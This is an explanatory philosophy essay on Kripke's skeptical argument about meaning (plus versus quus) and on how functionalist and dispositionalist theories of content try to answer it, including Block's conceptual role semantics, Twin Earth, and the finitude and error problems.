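# Can Functionalism Answer the Skeptic About Meaning, and What Follows for AI Systems?

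## What does the skeptic about meaning ask?

Meaning skepticism is the view that no fact makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. Its best-known source is *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), in which the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a skeptical argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Kripke's imagined skeptic asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". The argument matters to any theory of what thoughts are, especially functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind it is because of its role among inputs, outputs and other states. A functionalist has to find the missing fact in the way a system works. Whatever answer succeeds for people will also bear on whether an AI system can mean or believe anything.

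### Content and correctness

The content of a mental state or an expression is what it is about or what it means. The sentence "68 + 57 = 125" has the same content as the belief that 68 plus 57 is 125. Philosophers call any state with content an intentional state. In this technical sense, beliefs and desires are intentional states, as well as intentions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains content through the idea of accord. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat, a cat on the mat accords with the belief and a cat on the roof does not. If someone intends to see a play on Wednesday, going to the theatre accords with the intention and staying home to grade exams does not. Words work similarly. If "blue" means blue, the word applies correctly to a US postbox but not to a ripe tomato.

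Following a rule has the same structure, which is why much of the literature goes under the name "rule-following". Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 by the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. The skeptic asks what makes the first continuation correct and the second incorrect.

### The argument from 68 + 57

Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The figure is arbitrary, but everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so some such limit exists for each of us. Somebody asks the person for 68 + 57, and the person works it out and answers 125.

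The skeptic replies that the answer should have been 5. This is not a quarrel about arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which "125" might be correct. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anybody thinks. But whether "125" is the right reply to the question "68 + 57 = ?" also depends on which function the person means by "+". Perhaps, the skeptic suggests, the person has all along meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

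> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the person meant quus, the answer consistent with past usage is 5. The person's past sums cannot show which function they meant, because every number added was below 57, and plus and quus give the same results for those numbers. For example, ten plus thirty and ten quus thirty are both 40. If the record included larger numbers, the skeptic could replace 57 with a higher limit.

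Kripke concedes that the suggestion is wild and expects nobody to believe it, but it involves no contradiction. If it is false, some fact about the person makes it false, and the skeptic asks what that fact is.

The skeptic begins by asking only about past meaning, because two people cannot discuss the puzzle unless they take the meaning of their present words for granted. But if nothing made it true yesterday that the person meant plus, today is no different, and the doubt extends to present and future meaning.

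The skeptic can raise the same doubt about a general instruction for adding. A natural reply to the skeptic is that people learn such an instruction rather than extrapolating from examples: to add x and y, count out x marbles in one heap and y in another, push the heaps together, and count the result. Anyone who does this with 68 and 57 will get 125. But the instruction also consists of words, and the person has applied the word "count" to only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" the person meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless the heap came from joining two heaps of which at least one held 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5. The person's past countings fit either reading.

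A further instruction could explain "count", but the skeptic would reinterpret that too. Yablo (2011), in the lecture handout *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, remarks that self-given instructions only push the problem back a step. The person can stop somewhere and insist that this last rule has only one reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person must then explain what makes that rule immune to reinterpretation, which is what the skeptic was asking for.

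The argument doesn't need numbers either. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, discusses another of Kripke's invented concepts, the "tabair". A tabair is either a chair at the foot of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. If a speaker has never used the word "table" at the Eiffel Tower, their past uses of the word fit tabairs as well as they fit tables.

### A question about facts

When the skeptic asks "How do you know that you meant plus?", the question is whether there is any fact about what you meant. Ordinary doubts about knowledge, such as doubts about the external world, depend on the limits of our evidence. But as Boghossian (1989) observes in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, the skeptic allows you complete access to every fact about your past behaviour, mental life and physical history. Kripke adds that even an omniscient God would find nothing to decide between plus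 and quus. If Kripke is right, no fact settles which one you meant.

The talk of God and of justification is therefore a dramatic device, and the argument survives without it. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If I mean addition by "+", then some fact about my mental life, behavioural dispositions or social history constitutes my meaning addition.
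2. No such fact constitutes my meaning addition.
3. So I do not mean addition by "+".

A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. A fact "constitutes" my meaning addition if my meaning addition consists in that fact.

Hannah Ginsborg, whose view Miller sets out and criticises, rejects this reading and holds that the argument depends on doubts about knowledge. On Ginsborg's version, I cannot justify my belief that I meant addition, so I do not know how I ought to use "+". Because meaning something by a sign requires knowing how to use it, I mean nothing by "+". Ginsborg also asks why a failure to justify a belief, even with all the evidence, should show that no fact corresponds to the belief. That is a fair objection to the version involving God. But neither evidence nor justification appears in Miller's three-line version, and a theory of content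 has to deal with that version either way.

The skeptic's question also differs from two older puzzles about extending a pattern, which Yablo discusses alongside it. David Hume asked why the future should resemble the past, for example why emeralds, which have been green so far, should go on being green. Nelson Goodman asked which resemblance we should expect to continue. Call a thing grue if it is green before some future date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so it is unclear why we should predict green emeralds and not grue ones.

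Hume and Goodman both ask about predictions and take for granted what those predictions mean. Kripke borrowed Goodman's word "grue" to ask about meaning itself, as *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993) recounts. A speaker may always have meant grue by "green", so that after the date the word will be true of the sky and false of the grass. A complete record of the future would settle every prediction about emeralds, but a speaker who had it could still wonder which emeralds the word "green" was true of.

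### What an answer must do

Kripke places two conditions on any fact offered in reply to the skeptic. The first, the extensionality condition, is that whatever fixes a meaning must pick out the correct uses and no others. For "+", it must make 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57 and rule out 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers accept this condition. A state has determinate content when the facts about it meet the condition, and so settle what its content is and rule out any rival.

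The condition is hard to meet even for everyday words. Boghossian notes that if "horse" means horse, it applies correctly to horses in Imperial Armenia and on Alpha Centauri, but not to cows in either place. The skeptic can also make rival meanings harder to rule out by redefining quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to reach in a lifetime.

Kripke sometimes describes the difficulty as one of fitting infinitely many answers into a finite mind. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, objects that a person doesn't need to store the answers, only to be able to carry out a process that produces one in each new case. This seems right, and it shows that Kripke's description is misleading. But the skeptic can still ask what makes the process adding rather than quadding, since a finite mind could carry out either.

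The second is the normativity condition, which says that whatever fixes a meaning must show how the expression should be used, not only how it will be used. Kripke says the fact must show why I am justified in answering "125". Suppose I am tired and about to say "115". A fact that only let someone predict my answer would leave out that the answer is a mistake.

Commentators disagree about how strong the condition is, and about whether meaning is normative in any strong sense. On Boghossian's modest reading, the condition requires only that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use, and that we be able to read these off whatever constitutes the meaning. This adds little to the extensionality condition. Lawson reads Kripke as also requiring that a speaker have cognitive access to the fact that fixes a word's meaning, and that the speaker's grasp of the meaning guide their use of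 the word. This guidance distinguishes a person who is calculating from one who is calling out numbers at random.

### From words to thoughts

So far the skeptic has attacked only the meaning of words, but Boghossian argues that the attack must extend to the content of thoughts. If he is right, a functionalist cannot escape the argument by saying that thoughts get their content in some way it does not reach. Philosophers disagree about whether language or thought comes first, but the argument extends to thoughts on either view. On the view associated with Paul Grice, words take their meaning from the thoughts that people use them to express. The skeptic then cannot deny that words have meaning while leaving thoughts alone, because thoughts with content would pass it on to words. On the view associated with Wilfrid Sellars, thinking is a kind of inner speech, and thoughts take their content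 from words, so if words have no meaning, thoughts have no content.

A follower of Grice could reply that thoughts plainly have content, so the argument about words must fail. Colin McGinn complained that Kripke never supplied the separate argument against thoughts that this reply calls for. Boghossian responds that the skeptic can repeat the original argument. The skeptic can ask what gives conditions of correctness to whatever state in a person carries the content that 68 plus 57 is 125. Another thought cannot do so, because the same question arises about it. The state's past occurrences fit more than one content, just as past uses of "+" did. The skeptic needs to assume only that some state or event has content, which a functionalist about belief has already granted. Thoughts need not have parts and grammar, as sentences do.

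Reiland thinks this treats two questions as one. People normally use words intentionally, so it makes sense to demand that a word's meaning guide its use. Mental representation cannot in general be an intentional action, because acting intentionally already requires representation. The demand for guidance therefore applies to words but not to the contents of thought. Reiland adds that Boghossian has since changed his view on this.

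If Reiland is right, a functionalist about thought has less to prove, because their account doesn't have to meet the normativity condition on its strongest reading. It still has to meet the extensionality condition, because a belief about 68 and 57 is true or false, and something has to make it a belief about their sum and not about the result of quadding them.

### The candidates that Kripke considers

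The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten kinds of fact that Kripke's skeptic examines and rejects:

- the speaker's past behaviour with the word;
- instructions that the speaker has in mind, such as the rule about heaps;
- mathematical laws that seem to hold only if "+" stands for addition;
- a mental image, for example of a sample of green;
- the speaker's dispositions to answer;
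- the working of a machine, such as a calculator, that embodies the speaker's intention to add;
- an objective sense, of the kind that Gottlob Frege believed words to have;
- the simplicity of the hypothesis that "plus" means plus;
- an irreducible mental state with its own felt quality;
- a primitive fact of meaning plus, which consists in nothing else.

Many functionalists want a reductive account, which explains content without using any notion of meaning or content. For them, the dispositions and the machine are the obvious places to start.

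### How much the skeptic concludes

Suppose the skeptic is right to reject all ten. George Wilson distinguished two possible conclusions in the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts his distinction. The basic skeptical conclusion is that no facts of the sort the skeptic was looking for constitute a speaker's meaning something by an expression. The radical skeptical conclusion is that no one means anything by any expression.

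The basic conclusion extends the second premise of Miller's argument to every word, and the radical conclusion does the same with the last line. The skeptic needs the first premise, that meaning something must consist in a fact of this sort, to get from the basic conclusion to the radical one. Someone who gives up that premise can accept the basic conclusion and reject the radical one. Kripke takes this route on Wittgenstein's behalf, with a "skeptical solution" that bases talk of meaning on agreement within a community.

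Kripke calls the radical conclusion "incredible and self-defeating". If no one means anything by any word, then the sentence "no one means anything by any word" is also meaningless, and the skeptic has asserted nothing with it. The skeptic's premises have the same problem, since the definition of quus defines something only if the words in it have meanings. This gives us reason to think that the argument goes wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show where, so it doesn't help someone defend a theory of content.

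Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein held any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke endorsed neither the argument nor the solution, and offered only Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Section 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* does state the paradox that a rule cannot determine what to do because any action can be made to fit it. McGinn, John McDowell, and Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker object that Wittgenstein blamed the paradox on a misunderstanding and never accepted the skeptic's conclusion. Hossein Khani, in *A Critical Review of the Mainstream Reading of Kripke's Wittgenstein*, defends Kripke with Wilson's distinction, on which Kripke's Wittgenstein agrees that there are no facts about meaning of the kind in question but still rejects the paradox. Boghossian, who came to despair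 of a satisfactory interpretation of Wittgenstein, assesses the argument on its own terms.

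## What does a functionalist say gives a mental state its content?

A functionalist can make two claims about the belief that it will snow tomorrow. The first is that its role makes it a belief, rather than a desire or a pain. Piccinini (2004), in *Functionalism, Computationalism, and Mental Contents*, calls this claim "mental state functionalism". The second is that its role determines its content, making it the belief that it will snow rather than the belief that it will rain. This claim is usually called "functional role semantics".

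People often conflate the claims because they assume that a mental state has its content essentially, so that the belief about snow could not have been a belief about rain. Piccinini points out that this assumption turns mental state functionalism into a theory of content. Without it, someone can hold that a state's role makes it a belief while something else, such as the history of natural selection, gives it its content.

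Kripke's skeptic directly challenges only the functionalist claim about content. Suppose one person adds and another quadds, and each works out an answer and acts on it. By any functionalist standard, both people have formed beliefs, because inference produced these states and they combine with desires to produce action. The skeptic asks what makes one of them a belief about a sum. If nothing does, mental state functionalism also has a problem, because a state with no content would hardly be a belief.

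### From machine tables to causal roles

Functionalism grew out of the failure of behaviorism, which tried to translate talk about minds into talk about dispositions to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who enjoys singing in the rain and so takes no umbrella despite believing it will rain. A belief leads to a particular action only in combination with other mental states, so a definition of the belief has to mention those states too.

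Hilary Putnam's machine-state functionalism, which dates from the 1960s, does this by treating a mind as a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite number of states. A table specifies everything the machine does, in lines of this form:

> If the machine is in state A and receives input I, it goes into state B and produces output O.

In the version Putnam preferred, the table gives only the probability of each next state and output. Mental states are the states in the table. Believing that it will rain might be a state that leads someone to take an umbrella after reading the forecast, if they also want to stay dry. The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of, so a brain and a silicon chip could both follow it.

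A machine is in only one state of its machine table at a time, but a person who believes that it will rain may also want coffee and remember a birthday. Most functionalists have therefore given up identifying individual beliefs with machine-table states. A machine table also doesn't specify what its states are about, and Kripke's skeptic denies that a machine's workings determine even which function it computes.

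### Defining several states at once

David Lewis (1972) offered a method that most functionalists now use, building on a technique of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It starts from a theory of how mental states interact with stimuli, behavior and one another. A very small theory, with one belief and one desire, might consist of three statements:

- Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause the belief that it is raining.
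- A soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
- The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause the person to put up an umbrella.

To form the theory's Ramsey sentence, we join the statements with "and", replace the name of each mental state with a variable, and assert that the person has states that fit:

> There are states b and d such that rain falling in front of the person's open eyes tends to cause b, a soaking tends to cause d, and b and d together tend to cause the person to put up an umbrella.

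The result contains no mental words, only words for stimuli, behavior and causal relations. It also defines b and d together, which avoids the circle of explaining belief through desire and desire through belief. On this theory, someone believes that it is raining if a pair of their states fits the whole sentence and they are in the state that takes the place of b. Functionalists also require that only one pair of states in each person fits.

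Three statements are too few to fix the content of b, because the belief that it is drizzling would fit them about as well as the belief that it is raining. A fuller theory could distinguish the two beliefs by listing more of their causes and effects, and would define many states together.

Functionalists disagree about where the theory that defines mental states should come from. Analytic functionalists use only common knowledge about the mind, because they want to capture what ordinary mental words mean. Psychofunctionalists also use the results of experimental psychology. Critics worry that a common-sense theory is too easy to satisfy, so that even the economy of Bolivia might fit it. A detailed psychological theory risks being too strict, and ruling out beliefs in creatures whose minds work slightly differently from ours. Psychofunctionalists have more facts to use against the skeptic,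 because experiments can reveal things about how people calculate that aren't common knowledge.

Role functionalists hold that being in pain is having some state that plays the pain role, while realizer functionalists identify pain with the physical state that plays it. This dispute matters less here because the role has to pick out the right state on either view, so the skeptic can ask both groups the same question.

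### Meaning as functional role

Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, sets out a version of functional role semantics, which he calls "conceptual role semantics". Block assumes that thoughts are internal sentences, with parts that combine as words do. A sentence's role is the way it interacts with other sentences between perception and action, and a word's role is what it contributes to the roles of sentences.

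A symbol's conceptual role excludes most of its causes and effects and includes only those that bear on inference, decision and the like. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining. If herring occasionally amuse penguins, that isn't part of their culinary role.

Block's worked example is an internal arrow in the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" if, for example, the sentence interacts with others in these ways:

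- Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
- Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to produce "FELIX IS NOT A CAT" and to prevent "FELIX IS A CAT".
- Together with the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?", it tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

The list describes what the arrow does without mentioning what it means, as a reductive account must. Block explains ordinary words the same way. "Cat" has a meaning and "glurg" has none because only "cat" has the right kind of role, and "cat" and "dog" differ in meaning because their roles differ.

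Block also asks, without answering, whether the role should include what people actually do or what they would do if they reasoned ideally. The skeptic will challenge either answer. People commit the gambler's fallacy, thinking a coin that has landed heads five times is due for tails, and they get sums wrong when tired. If roles include everything people do, these mistakes become part of what people mean. If roles include only ideal reasoning, a functionalist has to say which reasoning is ideal without first assuming what the symbols mean.

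### Where the role stops

The small theory of belief and desire began with rain, which is outside the person, but it could have begun with a pattern of light on the retina. A "short-arm" role includes only sensory stimulation, internal states and bodily movement. A "long-arm" role also includes the things that people perceive and act on.

Putnam's Twin Earth story (1975) shows why the choice matters. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has the chemical structure XYZ instead of H2O. Each person on Earth has a double there who says the same sentences and draws the same inferences. Yet when an Earthling thinks "water is wet", the thought is about H2O, while the double's thought is about XYZ.

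The Earthling and the double have the same short-arm roles, so those roles alone cannot determine what "water" applies to. They therefore fail the extensionality condition, even without the skeptic's argument. Still, the two share something. In Block's version, each thinks "My pants are on fire", sees a swimming pool and jumps in, and it seems that one psychological explanation should cover both jumps.

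Block therefore divides meaning into two factors. One is the short-arm role, which the doubles share and which explains why they jump. The other is a relation to the world, perhaps a causal one, which makes one double's thought about H2O and the other's about XYZ. This also answers Jerry Fodor's complaint that rules for manipulating the word "Napoleon" could never produce a thought about Napoleon, because on Block's theory the rules do not have to do that alone.

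Gilbert Harman prefers a single, long-arm role. If an astronaut from Earth splashes down in XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water", the astronaut has said something false, which Harman explains by tying the role to the astronaut's normal surroundings. For someone who can't tell elms from beeches, Harman extends the role of "elm" to the minds of experts who can. Block objects that these extensions rebuild a theory of reference inside the role, so the difference between the two views may be only verbal. That seems right, at least as far as the skeptic is concerned, since both views need some relation between symbols and things.

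For "+", it is hard to see what this relation could be. People drink water, but they have no similar contact with the addition function. Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, quote Harold Hodes's remark that whatever links our words to the number 1 must differ greatly from whatever links them to Jupiter or to positrons. A long-arm functional role can include the heaps of marbles that a person has counted, but quounting fits those heaps as well as counting does. A functionalist will therefore have to explain the content of "+" mostly by the inferences inside the head.

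### Which inferences count?

Block says the crucial question is when two roles count as the same. Suppose you would infer "DANGEROUS" from "TIGER" and a friend would not. If every inference contributes to meaning, the two of you mean different things by "tiger", so you don't share even the belief that tigers have stripes. Since any two people disagree about something, it seems to follow that no two people share a belief. This is the holism objection, which Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed against theories of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a difficulty for every version of functionalism, because all of them define mental states in terms of one another.

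Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker have suggested in reply that a person's states need to fit the theory only approximately, or need to fit only a defining part of it. Identifying that part requires separating inferences that hold because of meaning from those that depend on information about the world, and many philosophers have followed W. V. Quine in doubting that anyone can draw this line. Block adds that even if we could draw it, the defining part might contain too few inferences to distinguish one concept from another. Without the inference from "cat" to "probably able to purr" and others like it, the role of "cat" may be the same as the role of "dog".

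Block himself suggests that we ask how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same, much as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. You and your friend would then mean nearly the same thing by "tiger", and the second factor can ensure that both of your thoughts are about the same animals.

This is a good answer to the worry about sharing beliefs, but it doesn't help against the skeptic. The symbol "+" may play very similar roles for someone who means plus and someone who means quus, and a scale of similarity would show that. But 125 is either the correct answer to 68 + 57 or not, and something has to determine which.

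### A role for "+"

In arithmetic, the defining part is easier to find than it is for tigers. Two equations define addition, where S(y) is the successor of y, the number that comes next after it:

> x + 0 = x
>
> x + S(y) = S(x + y)

A functionalist can treat the equations as patterns of inference. Someone has the role for "+" if they give x when asked for x + 0, and tend to work out x + y and take the next number when asked for x + S(y). To find 68 + 57 this way, they go down 57 steps to 68 + 0, which is 68, and then back up 57 steps to 125. Nobody does sums like this, but people who use the method they learned at school could accept each step.

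Quus violates the equations, which cover every pair of numbers, but it fits a list of past sums as well as plus does. Because 10 quus 56 is 66, the second equation requires 10 quus 57 to be 67, but it is 5.

In fact, addition is the only function of the ordinary numbers that obeys both equations. Suppose that a function f obeys them. Then f(x, 0) = x, which is also x + 0. And if f agrees with addition for some number y, it agrees for the next number as well:

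> f(x, S(y)) = S(f(x, y)) = S(x + y) = x + S(y)

So f agrees with addition for every number. If "0", "S" and "every number" have their usual meanings, the role meets the extensionality condition.

The skeptic will ask what gives "number" and "S" their usual meanings. Suppose a person has never counted past 124. Perhaps by "number" they meant only the numbers from 0 to 124, and by "S" an operation that takes each of these to the next but takes 124 back to 5. Both equations hold on this reading, and the person's past sums come out the same. To find 68 + 57, we start at 68 and apply S 57 times. The first 56 applications lead to 124, and the last leads to 5.

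The person might add a law that no two numbers have the same successor. This excludes the loop, in which 5 follows both 4 and 124. But the skeptic can propose that "S" runs through all the numbers with one pair swapped: 123, 124, 126, 125, 127 and so on. No number is missing, no two share a successor, and both equations hold, but 68 + 57 is now 126. More laws of this sort won't help, because they describe only the structure of the sequence, which the reordering preserves.

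Logicians have a separate worry about "every number". The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic, which include the two equations, are true of the ordinary numbers but also of other structures, in which extra "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones. Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, argues that we rule these structures out both by what we assert and by using an algorithm to compute sums. A theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum's supports this view. If the axioms are true of a structure whose addition a computer could calculate, that structure has the same form as the ordinary numbers.

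A functionalist might welcome this argument, since it relies on abilities as well as accepted sentences. But Button and Smith object that "a computer could calculate it" means that a computer could do so in a finite number of steps, and someone who doubts that we have singled out the ordinary numbers will also doubt that we have singled out the finite ones. Actual human abilities don't help, because people can add only fairly small numbers, and "in principle" again means "in any finite number of steps". *Models and Computability* (2014) also concludes that arguments from Tennenbaum's theorem fail to fix what we refer to.

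This worry is less threatening than the one about "S". Button and Smith stress that it differs from Kripke's, because a person whose "numbers" included the extra ones would still answer 125. This worry may also undermine itself. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses the reply that anyone who raises it needs the notion of finitude to describe first-order logic, because its formulas are finite in length.

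A functionalist has a more direct reply to the reordered sequence. According to functional role semantics, the meaning of "S" lies in how the person uses it, whereas the skeptic treats it as a symbol that still needs an interpretation. Someone who writes 125 after 124 is not following the reordered sequence. But this person has never counted past 124, so the reply depends on what they would write if they did.

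## Can a person's dispositions to answer settle what they mean?

A person's dispositions to answer can go beyond their past use. Someone who has never counted past 124 may still be disposed to write 125 next, and someone who has only added numbers below 57 would almost certainly say "125" if you asked them for 68 + 57. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, illustrates the appeal of such dispositions with an invented colour word, "karatakai", which speakers have used for the colour of a certain fruit when ripe. When they meet a shade they have never seen before, their past use of the word doesn't settle whether it applies, but they may already have been disposed to call that shade "karatakai". If so, it is natural to think that the word applies.

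Simple dispositionalism makes a theory out of this thought. For "+", it says:

> A person means addition by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers x and y, the person is disposed to answer "x + y = ?" with the sum of x and y.

Boghossian counts functional role theories as dispositional too, because a symbol's role, like a disposition, includes what the symbol would do in circumstances that may never arise. He also includes causal theories, on which "horse" means horse because people are disposed to apply it to horses. An objection to dispositional theories in general therefore applies to both short-arm and long-arm roles.

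*Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* (Boghossian 2015) separates three claims that dispositionalists can make. The strongest is that "means addition" means the same as "is disposed to give sums". The second is that science might discover that meaning addition is a certain disposition, as it discovered that water is H2O. The weakest is only that two people with exactly the same dispositions must mean the same things. Kripke mostly attacked the first claim, and Scott Soames objected that the weaker two might survive. Whether they do matters to psychofunctionalists.

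Boghossian argues against identifying meaning with a disposition, whether the identity is supposed to be true by definition or something we discover. Suppose you look at 68 + 57 and are disposed to say "125", but keep quiet. You are disposed to say it partly because you mean addition by "+". If meaning addition were that disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself. A functionalist can reply that a general disposition may explain a more particular one, as a cautious temperament explains why someone is disposed to turn down a particular investment, but it is harder to say which general disposition a person has.

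### Numbers too large to add

A person's dispositions rule out the original quus, since someone who meant it would be disposed to answer 5. But the skeptic can turn to the redefined quus, which gives 5 only where the numbers are too large for the person to have any disposition to add them. Some numbers, which Boghossian calls "inaccessible", have more digits than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person asked to add two of them would give up or die before hearing the whole question. Shorter notation, such as powers of ten, raises the limit but doesn't remove it, and we would have to define the notation in words whose meaning the skeptic also doubts.

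The finitude problem is that a person's dispositions fit both addition and quus, because the person isn't disposed to answer with either the sum or "5" when the numbers are too large for them to grasp. Boghossian thinks this undermines even the most cautious form of dispositionalism, because the dispositions are too limited to single out addition. A dispositionalist might insist that the dispositions single out addition anyway, and that explanations have to stop somewhere, but someone could defend quus in the same way.

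Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that even a drinking glass has infinitely many dispositions. It would break if struck in different places or at different angles. It would also break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before anyone got it there. Blackburn argued that a person's dispositions likewise extend to numbers they will never reach, and that the answer that counts is the one they would get by repeating, often enough, the procedures they are disposed to use.

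The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already a case of following a rule, which is what the dispositionalist has to explain. Blackburn could avoid the word "procedure" and speak only of what the person would do. Boghossian's more serious objection is that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri with the same physical structure it has here, while a person would have to be a very different creature to add inaccessible numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a person given a brain the size of the universe could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that the person has the potential to become world champion.

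Boghossian makes the same point with cars. A Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley when both are at full speed, and it would be absurd to say it can on the grounds that it could with a far more powerful engine. We can ask what people would say if they were sober, rested and somewhere quiet, though, because this changes their circumstances but not their abilities.

In 1989 Boghossian was less critical of dispositionalism. Kripke had objected that nobody knows what a person stuffed with extra brain matter would do, and that the person might go insane. Boghossian replied, following Jerry Fodor, that physicists can say how an ideal gas would behave without knowing everything else that would be true if one existed. His later argument doesn't rely on our ignorance. Even if we knew that an enhanced person would give the sum, that would be a fact about the enhanced person's dispositions,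 and the theory was supposed to explain what we mean as we are.

C. B. Martin and John Heil hold that people already have the disposition but something stops them from showing it. This view draws on cases like that of a glass, which is still fragile if packing protects it from knocks, or if a sorcerer stands ready to make it unbreakable the moment it falls. But the packing and the sorcerer are outside the glass. The limits on a person's arithmetic come from the person's own cognitive powers, as Boghossian notes, crediting Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird.

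### One column at a time

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) tries to account for sums of large numbers without imagining people with bigger brains. Most people can add two small numbers immediately. They can't do this for 1,091 + 2,906, but they would reach 3,997 by adding the columns one after another. Warren calls the disposition to reach an answer in steps like this a complex disposition. For numbers too long to work through, Warren proposes that people have a composite disposition. A person has a composite disposition to give an answer if certain smaller dispositions would produce that answer when linked together.

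Guardo works through an example with fifteen-digit numbers:

> 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825

From the right, the first steps are:

- 9 + 5 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1
- 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so write 6
- 4 + 8 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1

These steps give 945,366,953,405,264 when carried through to the end. Someone who adds very slowly might die before finishing the fourteenth column. But that column requires only adding 1 and 3, and they are disposed to write 4 for that. Likewise, with numbers that have far more digits, the person is able to add each column even when they can't complete the whole sum.

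Warren's proposal improves on Blackburn's because it relies only on dispositions that people have now. Guardo calls it promising as a reply to the finitude problem, but elsewhere compares the difference between a complex and a composite disposition to the difference between buying a house and buying the bricks for one. Having a composite disposition is just having the smaller ones. Someone who meant the redefined quus could have the same smaller dispositions, since they would also write 4 for 1 + 3. To rule quus out, Warren has to say that putting the columns together in the usual way gives the correct answer to the whole sum, however long it is, which is exactly what the skeptic denies.

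Warren also has to account for mistakes. Even a careful adder would get some of a billion columns wrong, so the dispositions that Warren links together must exclude the disposition to make mistakes. Warren accepts that the reply to the finitude problem depends on an answer to the problem of mistakes.

### Answers that should count as mistakes

Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers "28". We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. Simple dispositionalism implies instead that she means a different function, addition without carrying, and that 28 is correct. This is the error problem, and it also arises for words for ordinary things. On a dark night people may call a cow a "horse" if it looks enough like a horse, and if all their dispositions count, then "horse" means horse or cow.

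For this reason Boghossian finds it odd that Block left open whether roles include everything people do. Dispositionalists have to select only some dispositions and describe the selection without mentioning meaning. They usually propose selecting the answers a person would give in ideal conditions.

Kripke doubted that anyone could describe such conditions, because some people forget to carry even when they are well rested and free of distractions. Boghossian adds that the best conditions for us may not suit every creature that can add. Jabba the Hutt, the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, might do arithmetic best with harsh lighting, noise and no sleep. If meaning addition consisted in giving sums under conditions ideal for humans, Jabba could not mean addition. This is a reason not to identify meaning with one disposition shared by every adder, but it doesn't undermine the more cautious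 claim, because different dispositions could fix the same meaning in different creatures.

Boghossian's 1989 paper gives a more general argument. What people believe on seeing something depends on what else they believe. Suppose Neil sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. He may think so because he believes that magpies look like that, that magpies are the only birds nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has said that this bird is a magpie. Ideal conditions for "magpie" would have to exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead Neil to make such a mistake, and there may be infinitely many. To exclude them without mentioning content, we would already need a reductive account of what makes something a belief with a particular content.

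A functionalist has a partial reply. Lewis's method defines all of a person's beliefs together, so it doesn't need to fix the background beliefs first. But the skeptic can then ask what gives the whole set its content.

### Warren's three conditions

Warren selects dispositions that meet three conditions. The situation must be normal, meaning nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with their general cognitive functioning. The disposition must be general, meaning the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. It must also be stable, meaning the share of other answers approaches zero as the person keeps rechecking the sum. A person means addition by "+" if their general, stable dispositions in normal situations are to give sums. Forgetting to carry a 1 in the seventeenth column is a mistake because the person nearly always carries it in normal situations.

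This deals with drink, tiredness and lapses of attention, but not with Smith's case. If she forgets to carry when she is sober and rested, and again whenever she checks, then "28" meets all three conditions. On Warren's theory, she would then mean addition without carrying. We might accept this if Smith had never carried and defended her answer when challenged. It is harder to accept if she gives up her answer as soon as someone counts out two heaps of 19 marbles and gets 38.

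The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more general objection. Suppose Jones is disposed to give sums in the way Warren describes. Jones may mean addition and be answering correctly, or may mean one of infinitely many deviant functions and be answering incorrectly. A description of normal situations that doesn't mention meaning would have to exclude all of these deviant functions, and it is hard to see how it could.

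As it stands, the objection assumes that Jones could have the disposition and mean something other than addition. Warren would deny this, because on Warren's theory, to have the disposition is to mean addition. The objection needs a reason to think that Jones could have the disposition and mean something else.

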